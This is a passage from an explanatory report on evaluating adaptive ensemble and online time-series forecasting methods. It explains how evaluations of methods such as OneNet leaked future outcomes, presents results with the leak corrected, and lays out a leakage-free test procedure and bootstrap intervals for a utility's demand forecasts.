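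If the long-term weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the corrections are −0.5 and +0.5, the final weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The ensemble can therefore shift quickly towards the other forecaster after a long stable period without discarding the long-term record. Zhang and colleagues call the correction reinforcement learning, but they train it directly to minimise the error of the combined forecast, the simpler approach that the FoodRL paper did not try.

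Each forecaster also learns from its own errors, not the ensemble's. If forecasters learned from the ensemble's error, one with almost no weight would hardly learn, and it would be out of date when the ensemble needed it.

Across four datasets and horizons of 1, 24 and 48 steps, OneNet's average squared error was 53% lower than that of FSNet, the best earlier method. The table splits that average into ECL, the hourly electricity use of 321 clients, and the other three datasets.

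| Method | All four datasets | ECL only | Other three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet alone | 1.594 | 5.41 | 0.322 |
| Plain average of the two networks | 0.918 | 2.87 | 0.268 |
| Exponential weights | 0.797 | 2.34 | 0.282 |
| OneNet | 0.747 | 2.21 | 0.260 |

Equal weights alone produced 80% of the improvement over FSNet. Most of the rest came from ECL, where the errors are so large that they dominate the overall average. Compared with equal weights on the other three datasets, exponential weights were slightly worse and OneNet was only 3% better.

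### Scoring values the model has already learned from

All of these figures come from a flawed test. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, showed that researchers testing FSNet, OneNet and similar methods had scored the models on values that the models had just trained on. This is a form of leakage, the use in a test of information that would not have been available when the forecast was made. Their example has 5 input values and a horizon of 4:

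1. At time 10, the model takes values 3 to 7 and forecasts values 8 to 11, although values 8 to 10 have already arrived.
2. At time 11, the last missing value arrives. The researchers score the forecast and then update the model on values 8 to 11.
3. The updated model takes values 4 to 8 and forecasts values 9 to 12. When value 12 arrives, the researchers score all four forecasts, but the model has already trained on values 9, 10 and 11.

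Only one of the four scored values is new to the model, and with a horizon of 48, only one in 48 is. With a horizon of 1 there is no overlap, so there is no leak.

*Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2025) describes the same procedure. If the forecast really covered the next four values, the update just before it would have used outcomes that had not happened yet.

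The leak shows in the published results. OneNet's squared error on ECL was 2.35 for one hour ahead and 2.20 for 48 hours ahead, but a method without the leak should not forecast two days ahead more accurately than one hour ahead. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also report a test with delayed outcomes. In that test, OneNet's 48-hour error on ECL rose to 6.23, and its average error over all datasets and horizons rose from 0.747 to 1.883. That average was still far below FSNet's, which rose to 4.919.

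But PatchTST, a forecasting network that the same researchers left unchanged after training, had an average error of 1.619 on the same datasets and horizons. A model that never updates can't benefit from this leak. The comparison is only approximate because, as Zhao and Shen point out, the delayed test made one forecast every 48 steps (for the longest horizon) instead of one at every step.

### The results without the leak

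Lau and colleagues repeated the tests so that each model forecast only unknown values and learned only from outcomes already observed. They trained on the first 20% of each series and tested on the last 75%, which leaves plenty of time for drift. The table gives the squared error 48 steps ahead for DLinear, a simple linear model. ETTh2 contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer, and Traffic contains hourly measurements of San Francisco freeway use.

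| Method | ETTh2 | Traffic | ECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 3.39 | 0.77 | 26.8 |
| Plain updating on the latest complete outcome | 6.25 | 1.46 | about 10 |
| DER++, an older method that also retrains on stored cases | 3.17 | 0.71 | 7.34 |
| DSOF, the method of Lau and colleagues | 3.08 | 0.68 | 6.18 |

Plain updating nearly doubled DLinear's error on ETTh2 and Traffic. On ECL it cut the error by more than half, but DLinear without updating was exceptionally poor there. FITS, another small network, had an error of 5.26 on ECL without updating, lower than every version of DLinear in the table.

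The harm from updating on ETTh2 grew with the horizon, as we would expect if old outcomes caused it. Updating lowered the error one step ahead (0.39 against 0.47) but raised it 24 steps ahead (3.04 against 2.27). Delay can't be the only cause, because plain updating of DLinear on Traffic gave an error of about 10¹⁵ even one step ahead. The update steps were probably too large as well.

At every step, DSOF retrains on a random batch of 32 recent cases whose outcomes are complete. It also learns from the newest outcome before the rest of the horizon is known, using the model's own latest forecasts as stand-ins for the missing values. With a horizon of 4, it would use one real outcome and three stand-ins, giving the later stand-ins less weight. Only a small second network, which corrects the main model's forecast, learns from the stand-ins.

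Most of the improvement came from retraining on complete cases. With that part alone, the errors in the table would be 3.26, 0.68 and 6.41. Learning from a batch of recent cases is evidently much safer than reacting to the latest one. But even DSOF doesn't always help. On ECL, a newer network, iTransformer, had an error of 4.94 without updating and 6.02 with DSOF.

These tests are only an analogy for reweighting, because updating a network changes all of its parameters, while reweighting changes only a few weights. A weighted average always stays within the range of its members' forecasts, so it can't fail as badly as DLinear did on Traffic. But reweighting depends on the same late outcomes, and a researcher who updates the weights before those outcomes would have been known leaks future data into the test in the same way.

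Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act Now*, found the leak independently and showed that updating a model without the leak could do worse than leaving it unchanged. They also point out another flaw in the usual tests. Researchers often stop training before a validation period, choose settings on that period, and then start the test with a model that has never learned from it and is therefore already out of date. Liang and colleagues recommend continuing the updates through the validation period.

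### Adapting before the outcomes arrive

Zhao and Shen measured the effect of the leak by running FSNet, OneNet and PatchTST on five datasets, once with leaked outcomes and once with outcomes delayed until they would have been known. Errors were 107% higher on average with the delay, and the gap generally widened with the horizon. OneNet had the lowest errors with the leak, but with the delay it was the worst of the three on Traffic and on ETTm1 (15-minute transformer readings). An unchanged PatchTST had lower errors than the delayed OneNet in all 15 combinations of dataset and horizon, but it also used 512 past values as inputs, while OneNet used 60.

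Their own method, Proceed, uses current inputs to estimate what has changed since the last complete outcome. With a horizon of H steps, it does the following at each time t:

1. Update the model on the latest forecast with a complete outcome, which dates from time t − H.
2. Summarise that old case and the current inputs as two short lists of numbers, and subtract one from the other to estimate the drift between them.
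3. Turn the difference into factors that rescale the model's parameters.
4. Make the forecast, then discard the rescaling before the next step.

Zhao and Shen trained the second and third steps on pairs of past periods in shuffled order, which gave Proceed many artificial drifts to learn from. When forecasting 24 steps ahead on ETTh2, PatchTST had an error of 2.88 without updating, 2.09 with plain updating and 1.74 with Proceed. Across all the datasets, leaving out the drift estimate raised the error by 4.9% for PatchTST and 7.3% for iTransformer.

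Like an input-based drift detector, Proceed can respond only to changes that are visible in the inputs. It can adjust to a drop in demand straight away, but it can't adjust to a summer switch to electric heating until the first cold week.

Plain updating improved PatchTST in all 15 of Zhao and Shen's honest comparisons, but it made DLinear much worse on two of the three datasets above. The studies are consistent, since Lau and colleagues also found that plain updating helped PatchTST on ETTh2 at 48 steps, lowering its error from 6.57 to 5.72. But both errors are far above the unchanged DLinear's 3.39. A test of updating therefore needs a good unchanged model as a benchmark, not just an unchanged copy of the model being updated.

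Two later papers address the same problem. *Unmix Drift* (2026) also compares the latest complete case with the current inputs and makes a temporary adjustment for each forecast. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests longer delays in receiving outcomes while the current inputs stay available. Accuracy fell as the delay grew from one step to twice the horizon, so current inputs only partly make up for missing outcomes. The paper's main comparison with other methods uses the one-step delay, but the results at longer delays are a better guide for forecasts more than one step ahead.

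Reweighting an ensemble with partly complete outcomes requires only a few more error calculations, so the utility can score each step of a forecast as its outcome arrives. By contrast, Zhao and Shen found that learning from partly complete outcomes helped their networks slightly but took up to 96 times as much memory or computing time.

### Pretrained models that have already seen the data

A pretrained forecaster's training data may include the test period, which causes leakage even if the utility handles every date correctly. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) looked for 401 datasets in the published descriptions of 22 pretrained models. They found that 94% of the datasets, including ETTh2 and ETTm1, had been used to pretrain or fine-tune at least one of the models. Anyone who adds a pretrained model to the comparisons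 above should therefore check its training data first.

Overlap between training and test data is hard to check for because datasets circulate under several names. ECL also appears as "Electricity" and "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", and some collections contain rescaled or averaged copies of other datasets. Meyer and colleagues report cases in which such overlap improved scores by more than 50%.

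The utility's private records are probably not in any public collection, but a related series may be. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a model that trained on the German share index through the crash of early 2020 and then forecast the American index for the same weeks. It could reproduce the shape of the crash without having trained on any American data. Similarly, the training data of a model trained on Italian electricity demand for spring 2020 already shows roughly how a lockdown affects French demand. The safest test period starts after the last date in the pretrained model's training data.

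### A test procedure

The utility can test a weighting rule as follows:

1. **Record three dates for every forecast:** when the utility issued it, which week it was for, and when the outcome arrived. Use outcomes as first reported.
2. **Divide the history into three consecutive parts.** Fit the forecasters on the oldest part, choose settings such as the learning rate and memory length on the middle part, and keep the latest part for the test. Let the weights go on updating through the middle part, so that they are not out of date when the test begins.
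3. **Move forward one week at a time.** Before each forecast, update the weights only on outcomes that had arrived by the issue date. Make the program stop with an error if an update ever uses a later one.
4. **Run the benchmarks on the same calendar.** These are equal weights, the best single forecaster, the last known value, and an equally weighted ensemble whose members the utility retrains on a schedule.
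5. **Report the errors separately for each horizon and each regime,** such as ordinary weeks, the weeks after the factory closure and a lockdown.
6. **Put an interval around each gain** with a block bootstrap.
7. **Check the training dates of any pretrained member,** and score it only on later weeks.

Comparing the adaptive ensemble with an equally weighted one shows how much the weights add beyond the benefit of combining forecasts. The utility should also compare the ensemble with the best single forecaster, chosen using the middle part of the history. It can report the forecaster that did best in the test as well, but nobody could have identified that one in advance. Comparing the models with a forecast that repeats the last known value shows whether any of them are worth running.

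Scheduled retraining matters in this test because reweighting may only be compensating for outdated models. Zhao and Shen suggest that a forecaster could retrain from scratch once a month and make small updates daily in between. If learned weights don't improve the forecasts when the members are retrained on schedule, the utility can keep the schedule and drop the learned weights.

### How sure to be of a gain

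Suppose learned weights reduce the weekly squared error by 5 on average over a 104-week test, and the weekly gain has a standard deviation of 22. If the weeks were independent, the 95% interval for the average gain would be 0.8 to 9.2, which excludes zero. But forecasts four weeks ahead overlap, so their errors are correlated. As in the detector example, a correlation of 0.5 between adjacent weeks that fades over longer gaps triples the variance of the average, which widens the interval to −2.3 to 12.3.

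A block bootstrap allows for this correlation without a formula. The utility cuts the 104 weekly gains into 13 blocks of 8 weeks, draws 13 blocks at random with replacement, and averages the gains in them. It repeats the draw 2,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the averages. The blocks have to be longer than the horizon, and long enough for the correlation to fade, but much longer blocks would leave too few to resample.

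The bootstrap can't produce shocks that aren't in the data. If the test period includes one lockdown, some of the random draws contain it twice and others leave it out, but it is always the same lockdown. The interval is therefore a poor guide to the next crisis, which may favour a different forecaster. The only remedy is data from more crises, either from a longer history or from other utilities.

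A bootstrap over time doesn't capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test series. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which picking just four favourable datasets could make 46% of the models tested look like the best. A rule that performs best on one region's demand should also be tested on the other regions.

### How mistakes show in the results

Even a careful test can contain errors, and most of them leave a recognisable pattern.

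| Mistake | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Updating on outcomes that had not arrived | The error hardly grows with the horizon, as with OneNet on ECL, and rises sharply when the utility adds the true delay |
| Choosing settings on the test period | The lead shrinks or disappears on later data, and small changes to the settings remove it |
| Leaving out equal weights | The gain over a single forecaster is large, but a plain average would achieve most of it |
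| Never retraining the members | The gain grows as the members age and shrinks when the utility retrains them |
| Reporting a single overall average | One crisis or one dataset accounts for most of the gain |
| Treating weeks as independent | The interval becomes much wider when the blocks get longer |
| Using actual temperatures in place of temperature forecasts | Temperature-based members do much better in the test than in live use, especially at long horizons |
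| Testing a pretrained model on data it has seen | Its lead over models fitted to the utility's own records is much larger before its training cut-off than after it |

None of these signs is proof. Error may hardly grow with the horizon because demand depends mainly on the calendar, and a lead may shrink because the process really changed. When a sign appears, the utility can run two further tests.

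One test for leakage is to withhold every outcome for an extra week. A rule that uses only the outcomes available at forecast time should get slightly worse, roughly as it would with a horizon one week longer. If a rule's lead collapses, it was probably using outcomes that were not yet available.

Another way to check for leaked future data is to replace the demand record with a simulated random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise. No method can forecast such a series better than by repeating the last known value, except by luck. If the adaptive ensemble does so by a clear margin over several thousand simulated weeks, the test program is leaking future data.
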